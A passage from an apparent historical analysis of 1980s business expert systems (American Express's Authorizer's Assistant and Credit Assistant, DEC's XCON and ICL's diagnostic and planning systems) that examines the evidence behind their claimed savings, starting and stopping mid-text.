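The Foundation used American Express as its main example of how expert systems make experts more productive, but the only performance figure it gave was for the quality of decisions. It connected that figure to bad debts, which it said consumed a large part of card companies' potential profits, but did not report that bad debts fell. The test is reasonable evidence that the program met the testers' standard more often than the average authorizer did, but much weaker evidence that the company lost less money.

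### What the program could not take into account

One of two weaknesses in common sense that Kingston describes is that Authorizer's Assistant could not use anything an authorizer might infer from the name of the shop or restaurant. A person who sees a large charge from a wedding dress shop can guess why a careful customer is suddenly spending more. The program had the amount and the payment history, but these did not reveal the reason for the purchase.

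The program also could not allow for a cardholder's immediate circumstances. Kingston gives the example of a customer who explains that it is winter and his wife has given birth prematurely. An authorizer can see at once why he needs to buy things in a hurry. The program could use only the answers its rules covered, and nobody could write a rule for every family emergency.

Because of these gaps, the program held only the part of the authorizers' knowledge that knowledge engineers had managed to put into rules, and Time was too generous in describing it as containing the "cloned expertise of platoons of specialists". Authorizers could supply the rest as long as they made every final decision, but once the system began to settle some purchases alone, nobody was there to notice the name of the shop or listen to an explanation. Dzierzanowski and colleagues do not say how American Express chose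 which cases were safe to handle this way.

The blind spots could also have affected the accuracy test. If the testers gave authorizers only the written records, the authorizers lost the advantage of talking to cardholders. The program's lead is more impressive if the test used live cases, in which they kept that advantage.

### Start dates, staff and savings

Published accounts differ on when American Express started using Authorizer's Assistant and how much work the system did. *American Express Authorizer's Assistant* (Hernandez, 2001) adds a later account from Marilyn Stark, then the director in charge of the system.

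| Account | Start of use | Work done | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler Cox Foundation, 1987 | January 1987 | Supported 300 authorizers | – |
| Kingston, 1989 | Full use expected during 1988 | – | – |
| Dzierzanowski and colleagues, 1992 | Across the United States in November 1989 | – | – |
| Dr. Dobb's, after summer 1992 | – | Equal to 700 authorizers | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Hernandez, 2001 | Last quarter of 1988 | – | – |
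| Wiseman, 2003, quoting Computerworld | – | Equal to 700 authorizers | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

Most of the dates probably refer to different stages. January 1987 fits the first live use of the pilot, late 1988 the start of the production version, and November 1989 the completion of the national rollout. However, American Express also said that it had fully deployed the system for its US Personal and Gold cards in 1988, which does not fit this sequence. Some operating centres may have joined later, or the company may have used "fully" loosely.

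On this reading, American Express built a working prototype less than a year after starting the main project, then took another three and a half years to put the system into use nationwide.

The Foundation counted the people doing the job in 1987, while the figure of 700 is an estimate of how many authorizers would have been needed to do the system's work several years later, when the company may have had more cardholders and more purchases to check. It does not mean that 700 people lost their jobs, since the company could have avoided hiring many of them. No account gives the number of authorizers employed before and after the system was introduced. The Los Angeles Times complained that Feigenbaum and his co-authors gave only one vague paragraph to what would happen to workers whose jobs AI replaced.

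If an authorizer cost $30,000 a year, including overheads, the work of 700 would cost $21 million, so staff time alone could explain a saving at the lower end of "tens of millions". Dismissing all 300 authorizers employed in 1987 would have saved only $9 million a year. A saving of more than $10 million would therefore have to include avoided hiring, or lower losses from bad debts and fraud.

Neither Dr. Dobb's nor the Computerworld passage says which of these American Express counted, or whether it subtracted the cost of running the system. Computerworld attributes the estimate to the company. The two accounts give almost the same figures and may come from the same source, so the large savings are plausible but depend on the company's own estimate.

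### Credit Assistant

American Express studied why Authorizer's Assistant had succeeded and looked for similar opportunities. Its next system, Credit Assistant, went into use at one operating centre in August 1991 and across the United States that December. Authorizer's Assistant decided whether to allow a single purchase, whereas Credit Assistant helped staff decide what to do about an account that might not be paid.

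Statistical models picked out risky accounts, such as those with late payments, and put them in a queue for credit analysts. Analysts might review an account a dozen or more times over several weeks, and Credit Assistant kept track of what they had done. If an analyst telephoned a cardholder and got no answer, it advised whether to write, send a fax or try again later, and chose a date for the next review. In serious cases it could recommend cancelling the card.

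The system also applied the law of the cardholder's state. Dzierzanowski and colleagues explain that a debt collection method legal in Minnesota might be illegal in Maine. Analysts no longer had to remember these differences, although someone at the company still had to keep the rules up to date.

Before Credit Assistant, an analyst needed an average of 22 mainframe requests, such as calling up a screen of records, to resolve a case. The new system needed only one. It brought together payments, purchases, banking details, income, credit reports and the assessment from Authorizer's Assistant, then displayed the important facts and recommended an action.

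According to Dr. Dobb's, American Express estimated that Credit Assistant improved productivity by 20 per cent and saved at least $1.4 million a year. The productivity gain was far smaller than the cut in mainframe requests, which was about 95 per cent. Analysts still had to read the advice, talk to cardholders and make decisions, and faster access to records did not shorten those tasks.

If the saving came entirely from staff time, it was one-sixth of what the analysts had previously cost, which puts that cost at about $8.4 million a year. That would pay for 280 people at $30,000 each, a believable number for a national operation. Dr. Dobb's does not explain how the company made the estimate or whether it included lower credit losses. Still, a modest gain for a specific group of staff is easier to believe than a figure of tens of millions with no breakdown.

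Dzierzanowski and colleagues do not give the development cost, but they describe a core team of nine people and 18 months of development. If all nine worked full time, they spent 13.5 person-years on the system. At an assumed $100,000 per person-year, the labour would have cost $1.35 million, about one year of estimated savings. Hardware, outside trainers and upkeep would lengthen the payback period. The team spent much of the 18 months working out what the business needed and getting all the American operating centres to agree.

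The team had learned from the earlier system's connection problems and wrote the rules on ordinary Unix workstations, using a version of Inference's software that could also run on a mainframe. A conventional program in COBOL, the main business programming language of the time, fetched the records and passed them to the rules. Analysts could use Credit Assistant from their existing terminals, and American Express did not have to buy Lisp machines.

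This brought back part of the old problem. The mainframe staff released new software only on a fixed schedule and under strict procedures, so the developers could not change the rules quickly. They listed this as one of the system's main weaknesses, along with the limited screens of the old terminals. Keeping the rules in a separate knowledge base made them easier to edit, but analysts still had to wait for the company to release the new version.

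Managers could adjust how much Credit Assistant did without an analyst, letting it resolve more cases by itself when unusually many arrived. As a result, two similar accounts might get different treatment because of that day's workload. The system included tools for measuring how its rules affected operations, though Dzierzanowski and colleagues publish no accuracy results.

By 1992 American Express regarded expert systems as a stable technology and no longer a risky one. It had put its ordinary systems department in charge of changes to Credit Assistant and expected to introduce a third system, for new accounts, that November.

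### Thirty-five thousand rules

Authorizer's Assistant stayed in use after the publicity about it had faded. In 2001 Stark told Hernandez that it had run around the clock since late 1988. The core program contained more than 3,000 rules, and the entire system about 35,000. American Express had moved it from Symbolics machines to ordinary IBM computers but had never had to rewrite the original knowledge base. The first prototype had only 520 rules, so the staff must have added many more.

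Richard Barfus, the president of MindBox, a successor to Inference, told Hernandez that the system had at first covered only the green Personal card but now covered all the company's cards in the United States and abroad. He said that only five people maintained it, while most organisations would assign 30 or 40 to a system of that size. With a staff of five, each person would have maintained about 7,000 rules. Stark confirmed that the system had been in use for a long time, but Hernandez reports no confirmation of the staffing figure. Barfus had a product to sell, and he may not have counted the credit specialists who decided on the rules or the staff who ran the mainframes.

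Barfus said many companies kept quiet about successful expert systems because they did not want competitors to copy them. Stark attributed the silence at American Express to the industry's move to neural networks and other new technologies. In this case, at least, a lack of news after the early 1990s did not mean that the system had failed.

The system's age did create difficulties. In April 2003 Jack Gray, who had worked on the project since the mid-1980s, told other programmers that the company had asked the team to reassess the system from top to bottom. Gray believed that Lisp was the main reason for its success, but he expected pressure to rewrite the system in another language, so he asked for examples of businesses that still used Lisp to show to management.

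American Express later relied on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past transactions, so people do not have to write each rule. The Harvard essay quotes Ash Gupta, who ran credit risk at the company, as saying in 2017 that these models were far more accurate than the hand-written rules of the 1980s and 1990s. The company trained them on more than $1 trillion of transactions a year and could retrain them on new data faster than its staff had been able to develop new fraud rules.

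## Computer configuration at Digital Equipment Corporation

Digital Equipment Corporation had a clearer standard for judging its best-known expert system than American Express did, because a computer with a missing or incompatible part does not work. The program, first called R1 and later XCON, turned customers' orders for VAX-11/780 computers into complete sets of compatible parts. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University, began work on it in December 1978, and Digital started using it regularly in January 1980.

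Most computer makers sold standard systems with a few options. Digital let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. A typical system had about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives and cables. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams showing technicians where each component went. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of AI at Digital, describes this work as a bottleneck.

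About 20 per cent of orders were incomplete, according to *The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 history of the project. When an assembly plant received one, it built as much of the computer as it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or deliver the leftover ones as spares. Up to nine months could pass between order and assembly, so this question might come long after the purchase. If nobody noticed a mistake until installation, the customer had to wait again, technicians had to redo the work, and Digital might have to supply the missing part free.

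### One order, step by step

The technical report *R1* (McDermott, 1980) includes a complete order and the output for it from the program, also called R1. The order had 19 lines, for items such as memory, a printer and disk drives. One line was a packaged system, and R1 broke it down into its many parts, which helped bring the total to 142 components. The program then checked that all the components used the same voltage and frequency, and began placing units in the main cabinet.

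Two of these units were unibus adaptors, which connected the processor to the channels serving printers, terminals and some of the disk drives. Each adaptor's power supply needed a particular regulator, the H7101, and the order contained only one. When the program reached the power supplies, it could apply this rule, slightly shortened here:

- If the current task is assigning a power supply, a unibus adaptor is in a cabinet, the cabinet has room for the adaptor's power supply, a power supply is available, and no H7101 regulator is available, then add an H7101 regulator to the order.

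The new regulator met the last condition of another rule, which put the regulator and the power supply in the cabinet. This was forward chaining, as in the share-dealing example. R1 listed the regulator in its output as one of five parts it had added.

R1 left a larger problem for people to resolve. The order included ten disk drives of one type but only one controller for them, which could run eight. The program connected eight drives, left out the other two, and reported that someone might have forgotten a second controller.

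R1 was less reliable at choosing cables. It had no information about the customer's room, so it assumed all the equipment would stand in a line. It assigned a 25-foot cable to one connection that it estimated needed almost 37 feet. Carnegie-Mellon added a floor-planning function later in 1980, after about three months' work.

### Why conventional programs had failed

Digital had already tried and failed several times to automate configuration with conventional programs. McDermott thought these attempts had failed because the task required so much knowledge. In 1980 the VAX-11/780 had about 420 possible components, and the program needed data on roughly eight properties of each, such as its voltage or the number of devices it could support. Digital had no single source for these facts, and collecting them took about three person-months.

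The rules for combining components were harder to collect because many had never been written down. Experts could easily describe the main stages of the job but not the exceptions. McDermott repeatedly asked them whether anything was missing, and they usually said no. But when they saw the program make a mistake, they explained the missing condition as if it were obvious.

A conventional programmer would have had to put all these exceptions into a fixed sequence of steps before knowing what they were. Configuring one order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible next steps at each. In R1, McDermott could find the rule behind a mistake and add a condition to it, or split it into two rules for different situations. The rules belonged to separate subtasks, so a change in one subtask rarely caused problems in the others.

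This explanation is convincing, but it comes from McDermott, who built the successful program and does not describe the failed ones in any detail. R1 also started with an easier problem than configuring Digital's older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. McDermott later thought that Digital would probably never have adopted R1 if the project had started with the PDP-11. If the earlier programs had tried to cover the PDP-11, some of R1's advantage came from choosing a smaller task.

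### More rules and uneven accuracy

| Date | Rules | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Exceptions supplied by experts |
| June 1980 | 500 | Program rewritten with less repetition |
| December 1980 | 850 | New functions and corrections |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Further growth as Digital took over upkeep |
| 1983 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the United States, and some other machines |

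The prototype took about three person-months. It could already configure simple orders correctly, so the next 500 rules dealt mostly with special cases. Adding rules one at a time made the program easy to build but harder to understand. Four people at Carnegie-Mellon later spent four person-months rewriting it in a newer version of its programming language. They removed unnecessary tests and replaced groups of similar rules with general ones, which cut the program to 500 rules without reducing what it could do.

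In October and November 1979, Digital tested R1 on 50 recent orders. Six experts checked the results and found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that human configurers did not normally work out. McDermott corrected the rules, and the program then configured all the orders correctly. By April 1980, experts had examined its output for more than 300 further orders and had rejected nine, or less than 3 per cent. R1 had configured more than 500 orders by June, according to a shorter conference paper, also called *R1* (McDermott, 1980).

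Results in wider use were much worse. Between May and December 1980, assembly plants reported problems with about 40 per cent of orders. Many people at Digital had expected the program to get at least 90 per cent right. The reports fell about evenly into five groups: incorrect component descriptions, incorrect rules, missing rules, errors in the order as entered, and misunderstandings by the person reporting the problem. The last two were not faults in the program, so if each report concerned one problem, about 24 per cent of orders exposed a fault in the rules or component descriptions.

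The number of exceptions helps explain the difference. About a third of the rules did not apply to any of the 20 orders McDermott studied, so a test of 50 orders could miss many rare combinations of parts. Orders were also becoming more complex, and during these months Digital extended the program to all its American assembly plants and to a second VAX model. The problem reports let the company keep testing the program in daily use, which was valuable, but it was now testing on customers' orders.

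Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders and was 95 to 98 per cent accurate. The page does not specify whether one wrong cable made a whole order inaccurate. None of these accounts gives a measured error rate for the technical editors. The six experts expected R1 to do better than people, who have lapses of attention, but their judgement does not show how many errors the program prevented.

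### From complete orders to lower costs

R1 saved the technical editors little time at first, because the editor who had configured VAX-11/780 computers became its "supervisor" and checked its diagrams before they went to the technicians. Larger savings depended on plant staff trusting the output enough to stop checking every order closely.

The diagrams could also speed up assembly. They were far more detailed than the ones people had drawn, so technicians had less to work out. With fewer wrong or missing parts, technicians would spend less time taking computers apart and rebuilding them.

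In 1980, Digital's regional offices began running some orders through R1 on the day customers placed them. A salesperson could then resolve a problem, such as a missing part, months before assembly instead of leaving it for the plant to discover.

R1's accurate configurations saved nothing when the plant could not use them. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that R1 added the missing parts to every incomplete order. Adding parts was one of the main reasons for building the program, but the plant could not do so until the customer agreed, so R1's diagrams for about a fifth of orders were no help in assembly. The developers changed the program to configure these orders a second time, leaving out any component that needed a missing part. The change took less than a person-month and made many more of the diagrams usable.

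Delivery times may have mattered more than any of these labour savings. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, reports that almost every textbook or magazine account of expert systems credited XCON with eliminating a lengthy process of review and testing and shortening VAX deliveries by months. Faster delivery let Digital hold expensive parts for less time and receive payment sooner.

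### Three claims about savings

McDermott made the earliest claim in a 1983 interview with Chang and colleagues. Two later claims came from Time magazine and Digital itself.

| Claim | Who made it | What it covered | What it was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repays its initial investment every three months | McDermott, quoted by Chang and colleagues | R1 | The initial investment, with no amount given |
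| $25 million a year | Time, with no source named | XCON | Not stated |
| More than $40 million a year | Digital, according to Communications of the ACM | XCON and a related system | Not stated |

The meaning of the first claim depends on what McDermott counted as the initial investment. R1 was ready for regular use after slightly less than one person-year. If a person-year cost $100,000, repaying that sum every three months would mean savings of no more than $400,000 a year. Savings of $25 million a year at the same rate would imply an initial investment of $6.25 million. McDermott may have counted several years of later development, or the savings may have grown greatly after 1983.

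Digital also avoided much of the early expense and risk. The manager responsible for configuration wanted to believe the idea would work but would not pay for a prototype, so Carnegie-Mellon University built one first. The program drew on seven years of earlier research there, and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency had funded the research behind its programming language. A company that had to fund all this work itself would have taken much longer to recover its investment.

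Time's figure of $25 million is hard to interpret because the magazine seems to have confused two systems. It described XCON as a program that helped salespeople choose parts, but XSEL, a companion program, did that. Middlesex University gives the same amount without a source, so its figure is probably not independent evidence.

If Digital processed 80,000 orders over about seven years, it averaged a little over 11,000 a year, and the claimed saving of $25 million a year would come to about $2,200 an order. The saving per order would be lower if the company was handling more orders than average by the time of the claim. At an assumed $30 an hour, a full day of a technical editor's time on each order would cost only $240, so editors' time could explain only a small part of the saving.

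Faster delivery could explain much more of the $25 million saving. Suppose the parts for one computer cost Digital $100,000 and the company paid 12 per cent a year to finance its stock. Delivering the computer one month earlier would save $1,000, and two months earlier would save $2,000, which is close to the full amount. These figures are invented, but they show that $25 million is believable if XCON shortened deliveries by months. If the delay had several causes, other improvements produced some of the saving.

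The third claim covered both XCON and a related system, which the column does not name but was probably XSEL. The rise from $25 million to $40 million therefore does not show that XCON itself became more valuable. The higher figure may also reflect growing sales or a different method of calculation. Adding the two figures would probably count the $25 million twice.

Digital also had a reason to publicise its success. It had long supplied computers to AI researchers, and Polit reports that Digital was open to selling AI software. XCON gave it the image of a leading user of AI. The savings may still be real, but an estimate from a company that sells related products needs a clear baseline, and the accounts do not include one.

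### What upkeep took from the savings

Digital planned a group of 12 people to maintain and extend R1 in its first year. One manager led three people who collected component data, five who worked on the program, and three who helped other departments use it. Carnegie-Mellon had built the first usable version with less than a person-year of work, so one year of maintaining and extending R1 at Digital took more than ten times as much labour. The group had grown to 14 by 1982.

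The new programmers needed about three months to become proficient in the language, and the group took about a year to take over from the university. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, because a program that nobody updated would quickly become obsolete. This was especially true at Digital, where every new component could require new facts and rules.

By 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM. They maintained other systems besides XCON, so it is fairer to compare their cost with the $40 million claim than with the $25 million one.

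**Illustration, assuming that each employee cost $100,000 a year including overheads:**

| | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Claimed savings | $40.0 million |
| Upkeep: 59 staff × $100,000 | $5.9 million |
| Savings after staff costs | $34.1 million |

Staff costs would take about 15 per cent of the claimed savings, or about 30 per cent if each employee cost $200,000. They would cancel the savings only at about $680,000 per employee. If Digital had already subtracted upkeep to reach its $40 million figure, the savings before upkeep were about $46 million.

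The result depends much more on the savings estimate than on salaries. If the real savings were only $10 million, upkeep at $100,000 per employee would equal 59 per cent of them. The illustration leaves out the cost of computers and of the time engineers spent explaining new products. Training was another cost, because each new employee took Digital's 14-week course and then served a nine-month apprenticeship, about a year in all.

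A much smaller company could not expect to keep the same share of its savings after paying for upkeep, because upkeep depends mainly on how many products and rules change, while savings depend on how many orders the system handles. A firm with as many products as Digital but a tenth of the orders might save $4 million a year and still need nearly as many people to keep the rules correct. Forty employees at $100,000 each would cost as much as the system saved. The column in Communications of the ACM concludes that few companies could sustain Digital's level of investment, especially once a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages.

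XCON's knowledge base also became harder to manage as it grew. *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital* (1989), written by members of the company's own team, describes a decade of lessons and covers the group of configuration systems that had grown up around XCON. It cites a 1987 study of whether a version of XCON built with a new method, RIME, was easier to maintain, whose subtitle refers to "the problems of a very large rulebase". Middlesex University reports that XCON needed expensive rewriting to keep working. Independent rules had made early corrections easy, but this advantage weakened as the number of rules grew, much as Kingston had warned.

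### Changes in how Digital worked

XCON also affected Digital in ways that a count of saved hours would miss. John Sviokla studied XCON in *An Examination of the Impact of Expert Systems on the Firm* (Management Information Systems Quarterly, 1990). His earlier study, *A Field-Based Investigation into the Effect of Expert System Use* (1989), offers a useful way to think about these effects. It examined how Mudman, an expert system at the oil-services company N.L. Baroid, changed the amount of information the company could process.

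Digital's customers could choose more combinations of parts than its technical editors could easily check. XCON increased the company's capacity to handle those choices. Digital could instead have reduced the need for checking by selling a smaller range of standard systems, as most of its competitors did. A full estimate of XCON's value would therefore include any sales that Digital kept by offering more choice, and subtract the cost of supporting so many parts. The published savings figures do not separate these effects.

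Digital also had to organise information that had been scattered across the company, because R1 could not configure a component without a correct description of it. Staff had to collect these descriptions whenever engineers introduced a new product. Assembly plants could use the standard problem report form to tell the maintenance group directly about bad data. Some of the improvement in accuracy may have come from these changes, and a conventional database might have brought part of the same benefit.

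XSEL moved some of the configuration work from the assembly plant to the sales office. A salesperson could use it to work out which processor, memory, software and devices a customer needed, then send the list to XCON to add the supporting parts. Digital was still testing XSEL with users in mid-1983. If the two programs worked well together, the company could find a problem while the customer was still deciding what to buy, earlier than with XCON alone. This helps explain why Digital reported savings for more than one system.

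McDermott had expected engineers to doubt the program at first but was surprised by how long their caution lasted. By 1981 he worried instead that supporters expected R1 to become a finished, error-free program, when it would always make occasional mistakes, as a human expert does. Even after the program had become more reliable than people, Digital had to decide how much of its work to check, because too much checking would waste the time it saved and too little would let rare errors reach customers.

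XCON's success led other departments to start AI projects, including programs for preparing customers' sites and finding hardware faults. The departments competed for the few trained AI specialists and did not always agree on tools. One group of four specialists received two years' funding and then had to earn its money from other departments. Polit found that this favoured quick projects over longer ones that could have supported many applications, whereas American Express had the opposite problem when its fund paid the whole cost of a project. Digital responded by setting up an AI Technology Center, with a committee to make the main decisions and separate groups for engineering, manufacturing and customer service.

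## Advice for factories: ICL's expert systems

International Computers Limited (ICL), a British computer maker, used expert systems in its own business, as Digital did, and also helped build one for a steelworks. Bruce Hakami of ICL and John Newborn of British Steel described this system, ICLX, in *Expert system in heavy industry* (ICL Technical Journal, 1983). ICLX's users were technicians who had to find out why a production line had stopped.

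### A tangle of steel

The rod mill at British Steel's Scunthorpe works rolled 20-metre steel billets into thin rods on four parallel lines, called strands. The finished rod travelled at 60 metres a second. If part of the machinery stopped suddenly, the moving steel piled up in a tangle of loops called a cobble. Clearing a cobble on all four strands could take two hours. Staff had to isolate the equipment while they removed the steel, so technicians could do little to find the cause during that time.

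The mill's computers checked 1,500 alarm contacts every second, and for each cobble they kept a record of speeds, currents and settings over the previous five seconds. But only someone who knew the mill very well could interpret all this data. When technicians could not find the fault, they often advised the operators to "try another billet", which could produce another cobble if the fault was still there.

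British Steel and ICL began work on ICLX early in 1981. They chose this mill partly because cobbles were expensive, which would make the benefits easy to see, and partly because British Steel had an expert who knew the faults that had occurred since the mill opened in 1976.

At first the team made little use of the expert's judgement. They listed past faults and their symptoms, but after several months the list was still hardly adequate, so they added faults that had not yet happened. With about 40 faults, ICL's program produced a sequence of tests that was logical but not entirely practical. The team then asked the expert how difficult each test was and how often each fault occurred. Newborn concluded that the expert has to think about how a plant fails as well as know how it works. Experts also left out steps that seemed obvious to them, as McDermott had found at Digital.

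### Using ICLX

British Steel installed the system in August 1982 on an ICL personal computer, with a terminal next to the mill's control equipment. It soon covered 73 faults and 113 tests.

A technician could enter symptoms directly or type "BEST" to get a suggested test. ICLX chose the test by weighing how much it would narrow the search against how difficult it was. One test was to set a scanner to its slow speed and see whether a light flashed, stayed on or stayed off. If the light stayed on, ICLX ruled out a failure of the slow-scanner card. The technician could ask why ICLX had rejected that fault, and could postpone a test that was impossible at the time.

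When only one fault fitted the symptoms, ICLX named it. For example, it could attribute a main drive running at the wrong speed to a faulty amplifier module. It could also suggest another test to confirm the diagnosis. If no fault fitted, it reported that the fault might be new or that the technician might have entered a symptom incorrectly. It chose tests using the expert's figures for how often each fault occurred, but it stated its conclusions without probabilities. Technicians still needed oscilloscopes and other instruments to carry out the tests.

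ICLX was in routine use after about 12 months. British Steel also used it extensively for training, and added wiring to the mill because the work on ICLX had revealed gaps in the alarms. Users trusted the system more when they associated it with the accepted expert. They sent in comments and recognised their own contributions in later versions.

ICL turned the work into a product. Chang and colleagues report that in June 1983 it introduced CONSULT, a version for its PERQ workstation. ICL also sold a shell called ADVISER, a different system from the one at Scunthorpe.

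### Pricing avoided downtime

Newborn wrote that British Steel considered ICLX cost-effective, and that this was easy to show because downtime on a strand cost £9 a minute and a cobble cost about £1,000. The article describes a working system but reports no financial return, since it gives neither the cost of building the system nor the number of cobbles it prevented. The mill's computers already recorded cobbles, so British Steel could have compared the numbers before and after August 1982.

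The usual way to price avoided downtime is:

Yearly value = (hours avoided × margin lost per hour) − cost of false alarms − upkeep

The margin is the income from an hour's production minus the costs that stop when the line stops, such as steel and energy. At £9 a minute per strand, an hour's stoppage cost £540 on one strand and £2,160 on all four. The mill could make 600,000 tonnes a year, or 100 tonnes an hour if it ran for 6,000 hours, so the loss came to about £22 a tonne. That is far too low to be the sale price of steel, so British Steel was probably using something close to a margin.

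This price is right only if the mill has enough orders to run at full capacity. A mill with spare capacity can roll the missing steel later, so a stoppage adds wage and energy costs but loses little margin.

Newborn's figure of £1,000 for a cobble is harder to interpret, because two hours' downtime on four strands would cost £4,320. The figure may be an average that includes many smaller cobbles, or it may cover only wasted steel and repairs. If it already includes downtime, adding £9 a minute would count the same loss twice.

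False alarms also need a definition. Technicians consulted ICLX after something had gone wrong at the mill, so its equivalent of a false alarm was a wrong diagnosis, which sent a technician to test or replace a part that worked. A system that monitors a plant continuously can do more damage, because its false alarms may lead operators to stop production.

The following example uses British Steel's two prices, but the number of events and the cost of upkeep are invented. It assumes that £1,000 is the full cost of a cobble and that the other faults stop two strands.

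| Item | Calculation | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|
| Cobbles avoided | 40 × £1,000 | £40,000 |
| Other faults found sooner | 60 faults × 10 minutes × 2 strands × £9 | £10,800 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 20 errors × 15 minutes × 2 strands × £9 | −£5,400 |
| Upkeep | Part of an expert's time and hardware maintenance | −£10,000 |
| Net value | | £35,400 |

With these figures, the system would cover its running costs if it prevented five cobbles a year. Chang and colleagues put the minimum cost of building a full-scale expert system at $500,000, or about £330,000 in 1983, which British Steel would need more than nine years to recover. ICLX may have cost British Steel much less, because ICL was using the mill to test its own ideas. If British Steel paid £70,000, it would recover the cost in about two years.

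The number of avoided cobbles matters most, and it depends on what would have happened without ICLX. If technicians could usually telephone the expert, the system prevented few additional cobbles. It was worth more on shifts when the expert was away.

### MAES and the cost of stock

ICL wanted its factories to hold fewer parts without keeping customers waiting. The factories already used a materials requirement planning (MRP) program, which started from a schedule of computers to build, worked out the parts needed, and subtracted those in stock or on order. It then recommended which orders to place, bring forward, postpone, change or cancel. Employees called material controllers decided whether to follow each recommendation.

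ICL needed more time to buy the parts and build a computer than it had between a customer's order and delivery, so it had to base much of the schedule on sales forecasts. Whenever the forecasts changed, the program recommended changes to existing orders. If it recommended too many, the controllers could not get through them before the next run, or had to rush their decisions. ICL could avoid some of these changes by keeping spare parts, but that meant holding more stock.

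David Saxl, Rick Phillips and Bernard Rudd described ICL's solution in the November 1988 issue of the ICL Technical Journal. MAES, short for MRP Actions Expert System, used rules from the controllers and their manager to carry out some recommendations automatically and suppress others, leaving the rest to the controllers.

If the planning program recommends postponing a £30 delivery due tomorrow, a controller would ignore it, because contacting the supplier may cost more than storing the parts. A rule in MAES could discard such recommendations for every cheap part in that group of products, leaving the controller more time for an expensive part that might delay a mainframe.

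The controllers entered the rules themselves through menus and could change them until just before each run. They could also do a trial run that left the orders unchanged. They therefore had more control than the analysts at American Express, who had to wait for the mainframe staff to release new rules.

ICL had automated some of this work before MAES. A conventional program called Message Suppression removed less important recommendations according to their date and value, and other software confirmed some new orders. The developers ran MAES alongside Message Suppression and checked that the two gave identical results before they added new rules. A fair estimate of the benefit would therefore compare MAES with these older programs, not with controllers who handled every recommendation by hand.

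By late 1988 the Kidsgrove plant in Staffordshire was using MAES for orders of individual components. ICL was extending it to other plants and planned to sell it to customers. Saxl and colleagues concluded that MAES helped to reduce stock and improve service, but they gave no figures for either, and no development cost. The article on ICLX also describes a system in live use without reporting a measured financial return.

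ICL could have measured at least part of the benefit. MAES summarized how many recommendations it had carried out, suppressed or left for the controllers, and how much the recommendations were worth. The article shows the layout of this summary with the letter "n" in place of every number.

Firms can estimate the value of lower stock from inventory turns, which are the yearly cost of goods sold divided by the value of stock. ICL's figure was between four and five. A hypothetical firm whose goods cost £90 million a year holds £20 million of stock at 4.5 turns and £18 million at five. Moving from 4.5 to five turns frees £2 million once and, if holding stock costs 15 per cent of its value a year, saves £300,000 every year. Counting the £2 million as a yearly saving would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

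Even a measured fall in ICL's stock would not have shown what MAES contributed, because ICL was also introducing "just in time" production throughout its manufacturing operations, with parts arriving shortly before a factory needed them. Shekhar Nagarkar, who worked in ICL's manufacturing business, wrote in the same issue that the company expected its greatest benefits from expert systems for designing and making products. It thought other applications, which probably included planning tools such as MAES, had much smaller potential benefits.

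### CRIB and quicker diagnosis

Some of the ideas behind ICLX came from CRIB, the Computer Retrieval Incidence Bank, which Brunel University developed with ICL to help engineers repair computers. T. R. Addis of ICL described it in *Towards an 'expert' diagnostic system* (ICL Technical Journal, 1980). An engineer entered the symptoms, and CRIB compared them with groups of symptoms from earlier faults. It then suggested up to five tests, taking into account how long each would take and how close it would bring the engineer to a diagnosis.

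In one case from November 1978, a computer would not load programs from its disc or card reader. CRIB suggested five of 59 possible actions. After the engineer reported more results, CRIB's first new suggestion was to replace a particular circuit board, which cured the fault. The investigation took only four and a half minutes, but Addis does not say how long the engineer would have needed without CRIB, so the time saved is unknown.

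CRIB could identify only faults already on record. Addis estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of the faults engineers investigated were new. If CRIB saved 20 minutes on every known fault and nothing on new ones, the average saving would be between 10 and 14 minutes. Addis found that CRIB's suggestions sometimes helped with new faults too, by pointing engineers to areas they would have overlooked. Hartley (1981) explained in *How Expert Should an Expert System Be?* that CRIB had little knowledge of the computer's structure or how its parts worked, but enough to diagnose faults.

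Engineers also had trouble phrasing symptoms in words that CRIB would accept. ICL made a simpler version for software faults, which a new user could learn in less than five minutes, but its extended trial ended early because staff had other work. Addis reports no financial return from either version.

A planned successor, RAFFLES, would work out the best order of tests in advance. It measured uncertainty about the fault in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, and rated each test as follows:

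Value of a test = expected reduction in uncertainty ÷ time taken

Suppose there are eight equally likely faults. A ten-minute test that divides them into two groups of four removes one bit of uncertainty, or 0.1 bits a minute. A two-minute test that separates two of the faults from the other six removes 0.81 bits on average, or about 0.4 bits a minute. RAFFLES would select the shorter test. Where downtime is expensive, this can save more money than choosing the test that rules out the most faults.

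ICL returned to diagnosis in a pilot for its telephone service desks. J. D. Mitcalf described the pilot in the May 1988 issue of the ICL Technical Journal. The staff who answered calls would use an expert system to identify routine faults in a word processor, so that specialists could concentrate on harder ones. For an established product, 30 to 60 per cent of reported problems were routine. Building the pilot with ADVISER took only about two person-months, because the developers could copy most of the knowledge from existing manuals.

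The pilot showed the idea was feasible, but ICL decided this kind of system was unsuitable for everyday use. It responded too slowly for a telephone conversation and required too much typing. It would also have been hard to maintain, because many experts needed to update the same large set of rules. ICL planned to try a replacement called LOCATOR, which used a mouse and pictures, at selected service desks in spring 1988. Mitcalf expected LOCATOR to be easier to use but thought maintenance would probably remain a problem.

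## Why saving time and making better decisions are different gains

A program such as CRIB could save ICL money in two ways. It could help engineers find the same faults in less time, which is a productivity gain, and help them avoid replacing circuit boards that worked, which is a decision-quality gain. Companies often reported both as one saving. But the productivity gain depends on wages and the time saved, while the decision-quality gain depends on how often staff had been wrong and what their mistakes cost.

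For a single case, such as one card purchase or one broken computer, the two gains add up like this:

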